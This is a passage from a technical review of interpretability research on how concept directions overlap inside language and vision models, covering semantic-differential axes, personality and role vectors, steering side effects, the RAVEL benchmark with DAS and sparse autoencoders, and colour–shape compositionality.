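An arousal axis can be missing even when the second and third components explain clearly different amounts of variance. In AffectNet, a large collection of face photographs, the second component in two of the models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, explained about 29% to 30% of the variance and the third about 19%. The six emotions' values on the second component correlated at −0.92 between the two models, so the axis was practically the same in both, with its ends swapped. Yet its correlation with human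 arousal ratings was only 0.23 in one model and 0.03 in the other.

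## Character traits and scales of opposites that overlap

Valence and arousal resemble two of the three dimensions that the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues found in the 1950s, when they asked people to rate words of all kinds. In their method, the semantic differential, people place a word like *winter* on scales between opposites, such as warm–cold, soft–hard or ugly–beautiful. Answers on different scales are strongly correlated. People tend to rate soft things as kind, for example, and strong things as big, so Osgood's team could reduce dozens of scales to three dimensions with surprisingly little loss: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The same three appeared in surveys from many countries.

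A short grid works here because the scales overlap. If a researcher looks for *kind* and *soft* as directions inside a network and finds that the two are not at right angles, the overlap may come from a mistake in how the researcher found them, or from the meanings of the words.

### Twenty-eight scales in a language model

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for Osgood's structure in the input embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models. For comparison, they used a survey of 1,750 Americans in which about 24 people rated each of 301 words on each of 28 scales.

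They built each axis from ten pairs of antonyms. For the axis from cruel to kind, one pair is *kind* and *cruel* and the others are near-synonyms of these. If $p_j$ and $n_j$ are the embeddings of the two words in pair $j$, the axis is

$$d = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{p_j - n_j}{|p_j - n_j|}$$

Dividing each difference by its length stops one widely separated pair from dominating the average. A word's value on the axis is the cosine between its embedding and $d$. These values correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

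Kozlowski and colleagues then ran PCA on the table of 301 words with 28 values each. The first three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance. If the 28 columns were unrelated, the top three would account for about 17% by chance in a sample of 301 words. The scales clearly overlap, but roughly half of the variation lies outside the three components.

The first component is evaluation, both in the survey and in all three sizes of Gemma. The third roughly matches activity. In the survey, the second runs from *lazy* and *soft* to *sword* and *army*, which suggests potency. In Gemma, it runs from *plain* and *slow* to *spicy* and *fiery*. Potency could still be a direction in Gemma's three-dimensional subspace that combines components, as arousal was in the emotion studies, where it lay between two components. Predicting people's potency ratings from all three components together would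 test this.

The words' values on two axes can correlate much more strongly than the cosine between the axes suggests. For axes $a$ and $b$ of length one, and word values calculated as dot products,

$$\operatorname{cov}(w \cdot a,\; w \cdot b) = a^{\top}\Sigma\, b$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which describes how far the words spread in each direction. If they spread equally in all directions, the correlation equals the cosine. But suppose both axes contain a modest share of good–bad, say $a = (0.4,\ 0.92,\ 0)$ and $b = (0.4,\ 0,\ 0.92)$, with good–bad as the first coordinate. Their cosine is only 0.16. If the words vary four times as much along good–bad as along the other two coordinates, their values on $a$ and $b$ correlate at 0.43.

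The cosines in Gemma 3 12B are small, with many below 0.05 and many others between 0.1 and 0.3. But across the 378 pairs of scales, the cosine between two axes correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between the same two scales in the survey.

### A push along one axis

Let $a$ be the axis from ugly to beautiful and $b$ the axis from cruel to kind, both of length one, with a cosine of 0.4. Moving a word $w$ by 1 along $a$ changes its value on $b$ as follows:

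$$(w + a)\cdot b - w \cdot b = a \cdot b = 0.4$$

A push of 1 towards beautiful is also a push of 0.4 towards kind. If the two axes were at right angles, the push towards kind would be zero.

This geometry doesn't guarantee that the model's answers change in the same way, because every layer of the network lies between the embedding and the answer. To test whether they do, Kozlowski and colleagues asked the models whether they associated a word such as *winter* more with *kind* or with *cruel*, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They averaged over all ten antonym pairs and both orders of the options. Then they shifted the word's embedding along one of the 28 axes by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked again about the other scales.

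Pushing *winter* towards beautiful also made the model more likely to call it kind. Across all pairs of axes, the average size of this side effect rose roughly in line with the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest Gemma model, it reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs, and it was smaller in the two larger Gemma models. Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern somewhat more weakly. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similar side effect for personality traits, where pushing towards "nervous" also raised "careless" by 18% of the main effect.

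These experiments show that the overlap affects what a model writes, but they can't show whether the overlap is accidental. Even if it were, pushing the model along one scale would also move it along the other.

Overlap doesn't rule out independent control either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states that two features can change independently only if their directions are at right angles. That is true if we may push only along one feature's own direction. But a push along $a - 0.4b$ moves the word by $1 - 0.16 = 0.84$ on $a$ and by $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$ on $b$. For a cosine of $c$, the shortest push that moves a word by 1 on $a$ and leaves $b$ alone has the length

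$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

This is 1.09 for a cosine of 0.4 and 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9. Strong overlap therefore makes separate control risky, because pushes that are too long garble the text, as they did with Llama.

### 385 personality traits

Osgood's scales apply to any concept, such as winter or puppies. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) uses 385 scales that describe only personality, such as *cowardly–brave*. The human data come from an online quiz in which about 3.4 million anonymous raters judged fictional characters. Two traits count as similar if the same characters score high on both.

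On the model side, the team had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B respond to everyday scenarios in character, once for each end of a scale. They kept the responses that a second model judged to express the intended trait strongly, averaged the layer 20 activations for each end, and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector for each trait. Across all 73,920 pairs of traits, the similarities between these vectors correlated with the human similarities at 0.77. Excluding pairs of near-synonyms lowered this only to 0.71. The worst matches were scales like *Coke–Pepsi*, which hardly describe a character.

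The first principal component of the 385 vectors explains 37% of the variance and contrasts *knowledgeable* with *ignorant* and *precise* with *vague*. The second explains 22% and contrasts *warm* with *cold* and *forgiving* with *vengeful*. Geng and colleagues compare these components to the intellectual and social dimensions that Seymour Rosenberg and two colleagues derived from people's judgements of trait words in a 1968 study. Both of Rosenberg's dimensions run from good to bad, so describing impressions of people seems to require two evaluative dimensions, whereas Osgood used one.

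The sizes of the two components depend on the list of traits. If 200 scales measured only intellect and 100 measured only warmth, with vectors of equal length, intellect would account for two thirds of the variance. Reversing the numbers would reverse the shares without any change in the model. Two dimensions are also far from a complete description, because explaining 90% of the variance takes 21 components.

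A more serious concern is that the model's vectors depend partly on the human data. The prompts asked the model to be a named character, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. The characters for each end of a scale were the five whom people had rated most extreme. Traits that people see as similar will often share characters, and that alone could make their vectors similar. The 385 scales use ten characters each, but only 877 different characters fill those 3,850 places.

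Geng and colleagues ran a control without character names. On the 220 traits that worked with every type of prompt, the match with human similarities was 0.64 without names and 0.78 with both names and traits. Most of the structure therefore doesn't depend on the characters. But the two components come from the vectors made with names, so their match with Rosenberg's dimensions is less certain.

The vectors also partly predicted how people rated 256 other characters. The team measured how closely the activations for each character's lines of dialogue matched each trait vector, and the resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings. Some of the errors are easy to understand. Aladdin's clever talk, for example, scored as studious and disciplined, whereas people see him as a spontaneous goof-off. Geng and colleagues tested only one model and did not push its activations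 along the two components, so it is unknown whether the model uses them when it writes.

### 275 roles and 240 traits

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared three larger models and started with whole characters instead of single traits. Anthropic's Claude helped them compile a list of 275 roles, from *editor* and *jester* to *ghost* and *hive*. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five instructions, giving 1,200 responses per role. The team averaged a middle layer's activations over the responses to get role vectors, and ran PCA on them. They repeated the procedure with 240 traits.

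The number of dimensions varies between models even when the list and method are the same. Accounting for 70% of the variance between roles took 4 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. For traits, it took 4, 4 and 7, respectively.

To see which components recur across models, the team compared how the roles line up along them. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The second matched well between Qwen and Llama (0.89) but less well with Gemma (below 0.61). The third correlated at only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was nearly unrelated to either.

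The researchers named the components by hand after looking at the roles at each end. The question marks in this table are theirs.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | role-playing to Assistant-like | role-playing to Assistant-like | role-playing to Assistant-like |
| 2 | informal to systematic | collective to individual | collective to individual |
| 3 | solitary to relational? | empathetic to blunt? | passionate to robotic? |

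The first label has independent support. When the models answered as themselves, their average activation lay almost at the Assistant-like end of the first component and well inside the range on the others. But the way the team built the vectors favours a component like the first. If a model sometimes played a role fully and sometimes still called itself an AI, that role could get two vectors, one for each kind of response. The collection therefore contains many pairs that differ mainly in how far the model has left its usual character. These pairs can't fully explain the component, because the trait vectors have no such pairs and their first component still runs from traits like *conscientious* and *calm* to traits like *flippant* and *bitter*.

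Components of traits agreed better between models, with correlations of at least 0.70 for the first three. The team gave components from two models the same label only if their correlation was above 0.85, so some differences in the labels reflect that threshold.

Lu and colleagues also found nearly the same role components in the base version of Gemma 2, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and concluded that the structure probably comes from the initial training on text. But the base model processed responses written by the assistant version, so some of this similarity must come from the shared text. In *Where is the Mind?*, the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call the evidence for a low-dimensional space of characters "promising but still limited", because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

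### Overlap as an error

PCA's components are always at right angles, so they can't show whether named traits overlap. Researchers who want to control individual traits have to work with the traits' own directions, and they disagree about what to do when those directions are not at right angles.

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) regard overlap as a fault. They worked with image classifiers and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. The usual way to find a direction for "necktie" is to compare activations for pictures with and without one. In CelebA, neckties and beards often appear together in pictures of men, so their directions are similar.

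One of their own experiments shows how this happens. They added a timestamp to some pictures and a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp, but only to 10% of the others. Suppose the network represents the timestamp by adding a vector $t$ and the box by adding a vector $b$ at right angles to $t$. The difference between the average activations with and without a timestamp then includes

$$t + (0.5 - 0.1)\,b = t + 0.4\,b$$

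The estimated timestamp direction leans towards the box, although the network keeps the two perfectly separate.

Erogullari and colleagues correct this by adjusting all the directions together. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}} + \alpha\,\|CC^{\top} - I\|^2$$

The first part measures how badly the directions fit the labelled pictures. The second part is a penalty that is zero when all the directions are at right angles to each other, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The rows of $C$ are the directions, so if they have length one, $CC^{\top}$ is the table of cosines between them.

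For moderate values of $\alpha$, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they separated pictures with and without a concept about as well as before. Separation improved for "pale skin" but got worse for "young." In an image generator, moving along the old necktie direction also added moustaches and glasses to some of the example faces, while the corrected direction added only the necktie.

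The timestamp experiment provides the best evidence for the correction. The team had put timestamps mostly on pictures of people with blond hair, and the network had learned to use the timestamps as a shortcut for recognising blond hair. Removing the original timestamp direction from the activations made the network rely on timestamps a little less but badly hurt its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Removing the corrected direction worked well on both kinds of picture.

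A language model can have the same fault. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a direction for writing in analogies that partly consisted of the direction for the word "Imagine". Pushing the model strongly along this direction made it repeat that word endlessly. Removing the "Imagine" component prevented the loop and had no downside at normal strengths.

We know that the two things in each of these examples are separate, but the penalty treats every pair of concepts alike, even related ones. In CelebA, the directions for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" are among the most similar, and smiling does raise the cheeks. For the timestamp, a sample in which boxes were equally common with and without the timestamp would have given the right direction without assuming that concept directions are at right angles.

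### Overlap as part of the meaning

Kozlowski and colleagues defend overlap, citing a 1986 argument by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart that overlapping representations let a network generalise. What a network learns about kind people carries over to gentle ones if *kind* and *gentle* share part of a direction, but not if their directions are perpendicular.

The evidence comes from whitening, which rescales the embedding space so that the words vary equally in all directions and no two directions are correlated. Other researchers had used it to reduce side effects. In Gemma 3, it lowered the average correlation between the words' values and people's ratings by about 20%, which suggests that it removed something meaningful. But whitening also magnifies directions in which the words barely vary. These may be mostly noise, and magnifying them could by itself lower the correlation.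 A fairer comparison would make only the 28 axes perpendicular and leave the rest of the space unchanged.

Even a fairer comparison would use people's ratings as the standard, and people have biases. They may call someone they like both kind and clever on little evidence. A model that reproduces this bias will match the ratings better, even though the bias isn't part of what *clever* means.

Steering experiments give more direct evidence that traits overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that the directions for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and openness, are correlated. Forcing the directions to be perpendicular made steering much less effective, and the paper suggests that this pushed the model's activations outside their normal range.

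Removing a trait's overlap with another trait inevitably weakens steering somewhat. If the cosine between the two traits' directions is $c$, a push of length 1 along the remaining direction moves the original trait by only $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is 0.92 for a cosine of 0.4 and 0.6 for a cosine of 0.8. A drop in steering supports the paper's explanation only to the extent that it exceeds this expected loss.

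*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) nevertheless recommends making directions perpendicular before steering several traits at once. Its example of warmth and sycophancy shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Texts meant to show only one of these traits often showed both, and almost none were warm without being sycophantic. Nobody can tell from such a sample whether the model's direction for warmth includes sycophancy or the texts merely lacked counterexamples.

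### What would decide the matter

The cosine between two directions can't settle the dispute. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to the directions for formality, politeness and sentiment and found almost no change in how well the directions steered two models. If two trait directions of length one have a cosine of 0.4, adding a different random perpendicular vector of length one to each lowers the cosine to about 0.2, and adding the same one to both raises it to 0.7. If all these versions steer equally well, none of the three cosines is the true one.

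Balanced examples would give better evidence. For warmth and sycophancy, they would include warm people who criticise their friends and cold people who flatter their bosses, in the same numbers as the more familiar warm flatterers and cold critics. If the overlap disappears, it came from the original choice of examples. Antonym pairs can be balanced too. *Generous* minus *stingy* and *extravagant* minus *thrifty* both run from holding on to money to spending it freely, but the first runs from bad to good and the second from good to bad. Averaging them should largely cancel the difference between good and bad. Any remaining overlap with cruel–kind would then have to come from something other than both scales having a good end.

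If the overlap survives balancing, the next step is to remove it and steer with the perpendicular direction that remains. Removing the overlap weakens the direction, so it should be compared with the original at strengths that change the target trait equally. If the perpendicular direction makes the model warmer without making it more sycophantic, and the text stays coherent, the model doesn't need the overlap to express warmth. If sycophancy still rises, later layers connect the two traits even when their directions don't overlap.

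The model may still need the overlap to draw inferences, which is the benefit that Hinton and his colleagues had in mind. A researcher could test this by describing a stranger only as warm, asking the model how likely she is to flatter people, and then adding that she is known for blunt criticism. If the model has learned from text to expect flattery from warm people, the first description should raise its estimate and the second should lower it. If removing the overlap also removes this expectation, the model's estimates will be worse if warm people really do flatter more.

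## Cities whose attributes are changed one at a time

Facts about cities have right answers, whereas it is debatable whether warm people should also seem more flattering. Paris, for example, is in France and in Europe, and its people speak French. If a language model keeps country, continent and language on separate dimensions, then changing the part of an activation that holds the continent should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answers about the country or language. This is a stricter test of non-overlap than measuring angles or correlations, because it depends on the model's behavior.

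### Swapping part of Paris for part of Tokyo

Pushing an activation along an axis, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with *winter*, can move it to a place that no real text would produce. An interchange intervention takes the new value from another input instead. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, illustrate it with Paris and Tokyo:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the activation at the city's name in one layer.
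2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and stop at the same layer.
3. Replace part of the activation for Paris with the corresponding part of the activation for Tokyo.
4. Let the model finish. If it answers "Asia", the swapped part carried the continent.
5. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

Swapping the whole activation would turn Paris into Tokyo in every respect, so the difficulty is finding the right part to swap. Each number in the activation usually contributes to many concepts, so the right part is unlikely to be a handful of those numbers. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for directions in activation space. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the swap as rotating both activations, exchanging their first few coordinates and rotating back.

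The same swap fits in one line. Let $h_b$ be the activation for Paris (the base) and $h_s$ the one for Tokyo (the source). The $k$ rows of a matrix $R$ are directions of length one at right angles to each other, so $RR^{\top} = I$. The new activation is

$$h' = h_b + R^{\top}(R h_s - R h_b)$$

$R h_b$ and $R h_s$ give the positions of the two cities along the $k$ directions. Their difference is how far Paris's activation has to move along each one, and $R^{\top}$ turns those $k$ numbers back into a change to the full activation. Multiplying the equation by $R$ gives $R h' = R h_s$, so the new activation matches Tokyo along the chosen directions and keeps everything at right angles to them from Paris.

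For example, suppose each activation has three numbers and $R$ is the single direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$. If Paris is at $(5, 0, 2)$ and Tokyo at $(0, 5, 7)$, their positions along $R$ are 3 and 4. Moving Paris by 1 along $R$ to match Tokyo puts it at $(5.6,\ 0.8,\ 2)$. The first two numbers change a little, and the third stays the same, although the two cities differ there.

DAS starts with random directions and makes the swap for many pairs of cities. After each batch it adjusts $R$ to reduce

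$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}} = -\log p(\text{the source's value, after the swap})$$

For the continent prompt above, the source's value is "Asia". Only $R$ changes during this training, while the model itself stays frozen.

Nothing in this loss discourages side effects. A subspace that also holds the language would lower it just as well, because the training prompts ask only about the continent. Huang and colleagues therefore added a multi-task version, MDAS, which also makes the swap in prompts about the other attributes and penalises changes to those answers:

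$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log p(\text{the base's own value of attribute } j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of other attributes.

The rotation problem remains within each subspace. The swap depends on $R$ only through $R^{\top}R$, which doesn't change when the $k$ directions are rotated among themselves. DAS can therefore find a subspace for the continent, but the individual directions inside it are arbitrary. The test does constrain how attributes are separated, because swapping a subspace that mixes continent and language would change both.

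### Scores for changing one fact and keeping the rest

RAVEL is a benchmark for this kind of test. It covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with four to six attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. A verb's attributes are its definition, past tense, pronunciation and third-person singular. Huang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 7B on facts it reliably recalled. For cities, they kept 800 names and a set of prompts that the model answered correctly 97% of the time.

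The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The isolation score is the share of answers about the other attributes that stay correct, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two.

For cities, a swap that did nothing would still score about 49% overall, because its isolation score would be about 97% and its cause score about zero. On entities not seen in training, PCA scored 39.5% over all five types, a linear probe 48.8%, DAS 56.5% and MDAS 60.1%. (The probe finds a subspace whose removal stops a simple classifier from predicting the attribute.) PCA did worse than doing nothing, and about as badly as swapping the entire activation, which scored 40.5%. PCA picks out the directions along which cities vary most, and these evidently don't hold one attribute each.

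The separate scores for unseen cities are more informative than the averages. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Country: cause | Country: isolation | Continent: cause | Continent: isolation | Language: cause | Language: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 58.6 | 36.3 | 45.2 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0 | 40.4 | 15.2 | 82.5 | 5.0 | 91.8 |
| Linear probe | 55.8 | 38.2 | 21.0 | 89.4 | 48.0 | 44.6 |
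| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 86.4 | 67.3 | 74.0 | 36.3 |
| MDAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 69.2 | 92.1 | 51.7 | 86.4 |

DAS changes the country in 84% of cases but leaves only 30% of the other answers unchanged. The penalty in MDAS raises this second figure, the isolation score, to 83%, but the country then changes in only 66% of cases. With familiar cities and new prompts, MDAS changes the language only 20% of the time, so its 90% isolation score there is little evidence that it can change the language separately from other attributes.

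The isolation score can also hide interference between the two attributes that matter most, because it averages over the five attributes that weren't swapped. If swapping the country always changed the language but none of the other four attributes, the score would still be 80%.

The successful subspaces are also much larger than a column in a kinship grid. The activations have 4,096 numbers, and Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions per attribute. MDAS did well with about 4% of the available directions, but for most attributes 512 or 2,048 worked best. Some of this size is unavoidable, since a single direction would hardly separate 158 countries. But two non-overlapping subspaces of 2,048 directions would fill the whole space, so a third would have to overlap with them. DAS learns each attribute's subspace separately and doesn't require the subspaces to be at right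 angles. A good isolation score is therefore evidence that changing one attribute leaves the answers about the others unchanged, but the subspaces may still overlap.

### Thousands of ready-made features

The main rival to DAS is the sparse autoencoder, which Wu and colleagues used to break down activations in their study of emotion words. In the basic version that Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, describe, an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of weights $z$, one for each learned pattern and most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the weighted patterns to get an approximation $\hat h$. Training minimises

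$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first part measures what the approximation misses, and the second pushes the weights towards zero, like the penalty in SPoSE.

Huang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 patterns, called features, on Wikipedia sentences that mentioned the entities. They then used a classifier to pick the features that best predicted an attribute. To change a city's continent, they replaced the weights of the features selected for that attribute with those from another city and decoded the result.

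The autoencoder's overall score was 48.6%, about the same as doing nothing. It had almost no effect on language, with a cause score of 5%. One possible reason is that the classifier needs only enough features to recognise a language, while the model may also use features that the classifier left out. The autoencoder also never reproduces an activation perfectly, so decoding can alter the answers even without a swap.

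The comparison favours DAS, which trains on the kind of swap that the test uses. The autoencoder learns only to reconstruct activations, without any information about countries or continents. Its advantage is that one set of features can serve for any attribute, including ones that nobody has thought of. DAS needs someone to name the attribute and supply its values first, so it can be used to test the columns of a grid but not to find them.

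In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the autoencoder more fairly by also using interventions to train the selection of its features. They applied the same selection method to principal components and to neurons, the individual numbers in the activation. The autoencoder's features still did no better than neurons. Training the autoencoder differently hasn't clearly helped either. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) discourages autoencoders from splitting one concept over several features, but its version scored about the same on RAVEL as the standard one.

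### Newer models and a high floor

The 2025 benchmark covers only the country, continent and language of cities, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the test prompts ask about the attribute that the swap should change, and the other half ask about a different attribute. The single score is the share of correct outcomes.

Two later papers add comparisons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports an open competition in which one team extended DAS with nonlinear functions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) measures the score of a random subspace and tests a new method that takes the expected answers from the model instead of from a list of facts. The table shows the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B at each method's best layer.

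| Method | Country | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 51 | 62 | 57 |
| PCA | 54 | 74 | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 57 | 72 | 57 |
| Neurons | 59 | 80 | 64 |
| Muratore and Mathis's method | 63 | 77 | 67 |
| DAS | 64 | 83 | 70 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step | 79 | 89 | 79 |

The random subspace result changes how to interpret the other rows. In a multiple-choice task, Muratore and Mathis found that swapping a random subspace scored almost exactly the same as swapping nothing. If that also holds for cities, the model keeps its original answer. That answer is correct for the half of the prompts that ask about an attribute that isn't being changed, and for the other half whenever the two cities share the value. Two cities often share a continent but rarely a country, which would explain why the floor is 62% for continents and 51% for countries.

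DAS covers only about a quarter of the distance from that floor to a perfect score for country, 30% for language and 55% for continent. The nonlinear version covers 57%, 51% and 71%. The autoencoder's score for language is no higher than the floor.

Since the benchmark combines the results from both kinds of prompt into one number, a score of 70% could come from swaps that fail to change the language or from swaps that also change other things. It could also mean that the subspace works perfectly for some cities and not at all for others.

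Li and colleagues demonstrate this last possibility with a small model trained on a logic task. The correct output is true if conditions A and B both hold, or if C holds. DAS found a subspace in an early position that seemed to carry the output, with a score of 78%. When the team sorted the inputs by which swaps worked, the well-explained group consisted mostly of inputs for which A and B did not both hold. For those inputs, the output depends on C alone, so a subspace that tracks only C appears to carry the output.

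The score fits this explanation. Each condition is true half the time, so A and B both hold in a quarter of the inputs. If the source's C is true, the swap gives the right output regardless of anything else. If it is false, the swap works only when the two inputs agree on whether A and B both hold, which happens with a probability of $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. A subspace that carried only C would therefore score

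$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625 \approx 0.81$$

A supposed language subspace could similarly hold only the country and still succeed for every city whose country settles its language.

### When one attribute settles another

RAVEL's scoring treats a swap of the country as perfect if it puts Paris in Japan but keeps it in Europe and French-speaking. A city in Japan is in Asia, and its people almost certainly speak Japanese, so a person who believed that Paris was in Japan would change the other answers too. Huang and colleagues note that some benchmarks for editing a model's stored facts, such as RippleEdits, consider what one fact implies about another, whereas RAVEL tests whether one attribute can be changed without changing the others.

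So a low isolation score may describe the model correctly. Swapping in both directions would help to tell three arrangements apart:

| How the model holds the two facts | After swapping the country | After swapping the continent |
|---|---|---|
| It stores them separately | Continent stays | Country stays |
| It works out the continent from the country in a later layer | Continent changes | Country stays |
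| It reads both from the same directions | Continent changes | Country changes |

If the model computes the continent from the country, no method can isolate the country before the layer where this happens. After that layer, isolating the country becomes possible because the model represents both facts.

The results for Llama 2 7B are compatible with a gradual process of this kind. With MDAS, the isolation score for the country rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16. The early activation may mainly identify the city, and if so, changing it affects every fact that the model later looks up. With both DAS and MDAS, swapping the country also disturbed other answers more than swapping the continent did. We would expect this if the model derived the continent from the country, but it's weak evidence because there are far more countries than continents. A country subspace therefore has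 to carry more information, some of which may concern other attributes.

How closely two attributes are related in the world doesn't predict very well how hard they are to separate. A city's country determines its continent, yet MDAS largely separated the two. Latitude and longitude are much less closely related, but Huang and colleagues couldn't isolate either from the other. Perhaps the model derives both from one representation of the place, or processes them alike because the prompts are similar and the answers are numerical. The other pair that was hard to separate was country and language, whereas language and continent could be separated.

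A failure to isolate is hard to interpret because a better method may succeed on the same activations. DAS's isolation score of 30% for country reflects the method more than the model, since MDAS reached 83%. The failure to separate country and language is stronger evidence of a real property of the model, because all five supervised methods failed on that pair despite having different training objectives. But all five worked on a single layer and a single word position at a time, and none used a nonlinear map. The nonlinear version of DAS later improved results, though on a different model, so these failures may not be final.

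Pairs of cities that differ in only one attribute could help separate language from country. Geneva and Zurich are in the same country but have different main languages. If swapping the language subspace from Geneva into Zurich changes the answer from German to French, that subspace contains more than the country. Vienna and Berlin share a language but are in different countries. If swapping the country subspace from Berlin into Vienna changes Austria to Germany and the model still answers "German", we learn little about whether the country subspace also contains language, because the answer should be German in both cities. Most randomly chosen pairs differ in both attributes, so they can't replace Geneva and Zurich as a test of what the language subspace contains.

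### Effects the model doesn't normally use

A swap that changes only the intended answer might still work through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text. Muratore and Mathis cite this objection from Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who argued that a subspace can change an output through a pathway unrelated to the feature it supposedly represents.

Suppose an activation includes two numbers. The first is +1 for European cities and −1 for Asian ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every city, but a positive value would push the model's answer towards "Europe" and a negative value would push it towards "Asia". The model normally gets the continent from elsewhere in the activation. In these two coordinates, Paris is at $(1, 0)$ and Tokyo is at $(-1, 0)$.

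DAS could choose the diagonal direction $R = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The swap gives

$$(1, 0) + \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} \times \frac{-1 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, -1)$$

The second number is now −1, and if this push is strong enough, the model outputs "Asia". Yet the first number has no effect on the model and the second carries no information about the continent, so swapping either one alone would not change the answer.

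Testing on new cities doesn't solve this problem, because the trick works for any European city and any Asian source. It does reveal memorisation, though. In RAVEL, linear probes predicted longitude correctly for every city they had trained on but only 13% of new ones.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and other researchers who work on DAS replied in 2024 that reasonable explanations can also meet the critics' definition of an illusion. They attributed the critics' practical examples to how the subspaces were trained and evaluated.

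Changing one detail of the example illustrates the first part of the reply. Suppose both numbers are +1 for European cities and −1 for Asian ones, and later layers still read only the second. Swapping along the diagonal moves Paris from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, -1)$. The change to the first number still has no effect, but the second number encodes the continent and the model uses it. So finding an unread component in a direction doesn't prove that the effect is artificial.

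A better check is to measure the component that later layers read. In ordinary text, this component should differ between European and Asian cities by about as much as the swap changes it. It doesn't differ at all in the first example, and it differs by exactly the right amount in the second. The check is much harder in a real network. In Llama 2 7B, each of the 16 layers after layer 16 can read different directions, so there may be no clean division between the directions that are read and the rest.

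This uncertainty matters most for the highest scores in the table. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible nonlinear methods can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. In their competition, a version of DAS with an extra network during training did no better on cities than the one with a simple nonlinear step, so greater flexibility alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Neither version has yet been tested with the additional controls Arad and colleagues call for.

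## Colours and shapes in image models

Few pairs of cities differ in only one attribute, which makes it hard to tell whether a network stores two attributes separately. With pictures of simple objects, researchers can avoid this problem by drawing every colour with every shape equally often. Colour and shape are then uncorrelated, so any overlap between a network's colour and shape directions can't come from an uneven choice of examples, which was the cause with neckties and beards.

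In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP with three colours and three shapes. They averaged its vectors for all pictures with a given colour or shape, such as all red objects, and compared these averages after centring the data. The colour vectors were roughly at right angles to the shape vectors, but not to each other. Three centred vectors add up to zero, so they cannot all be at right angles to each other. If they are equally long, they must point 120 degrees apart, a cosine of −0.5.

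PCA makes its directions perpendicular, so it can't return one direction for each colour. Stein and colleagues used a linear model to predict combinations such as small and white in bird photographs labelled by colour and size. The model scored 0.81 out of 1 with the labelled averages, 0.66 with PCA's directions and 0.45 with random ones.

### Why new combinations may require right angles

A network that knows red circles and blue squares should also recognise a red square when it first meets one. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that it forces a particular geometry on the network. Their theorem is about a network that assigns each picture a fixed vector, and linear classifiers that read colour, shape and other concepts from it.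 They require three things of the classifiers:

- Divisibility: every combination of values has a region of the space where the classifiers report that combination.
- Transferability: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the classifiers are right about all of them.
- Stability: the classifiers give the same probabilities for a picture whichever permitted set they trained on.

A permitted set contains either one more than half of all combinations, or one combination plus every combination that differs from it in exactly one concept. With six yes-or-no concepts, a permitted set contains 33 or 7 of the 64 combinations.

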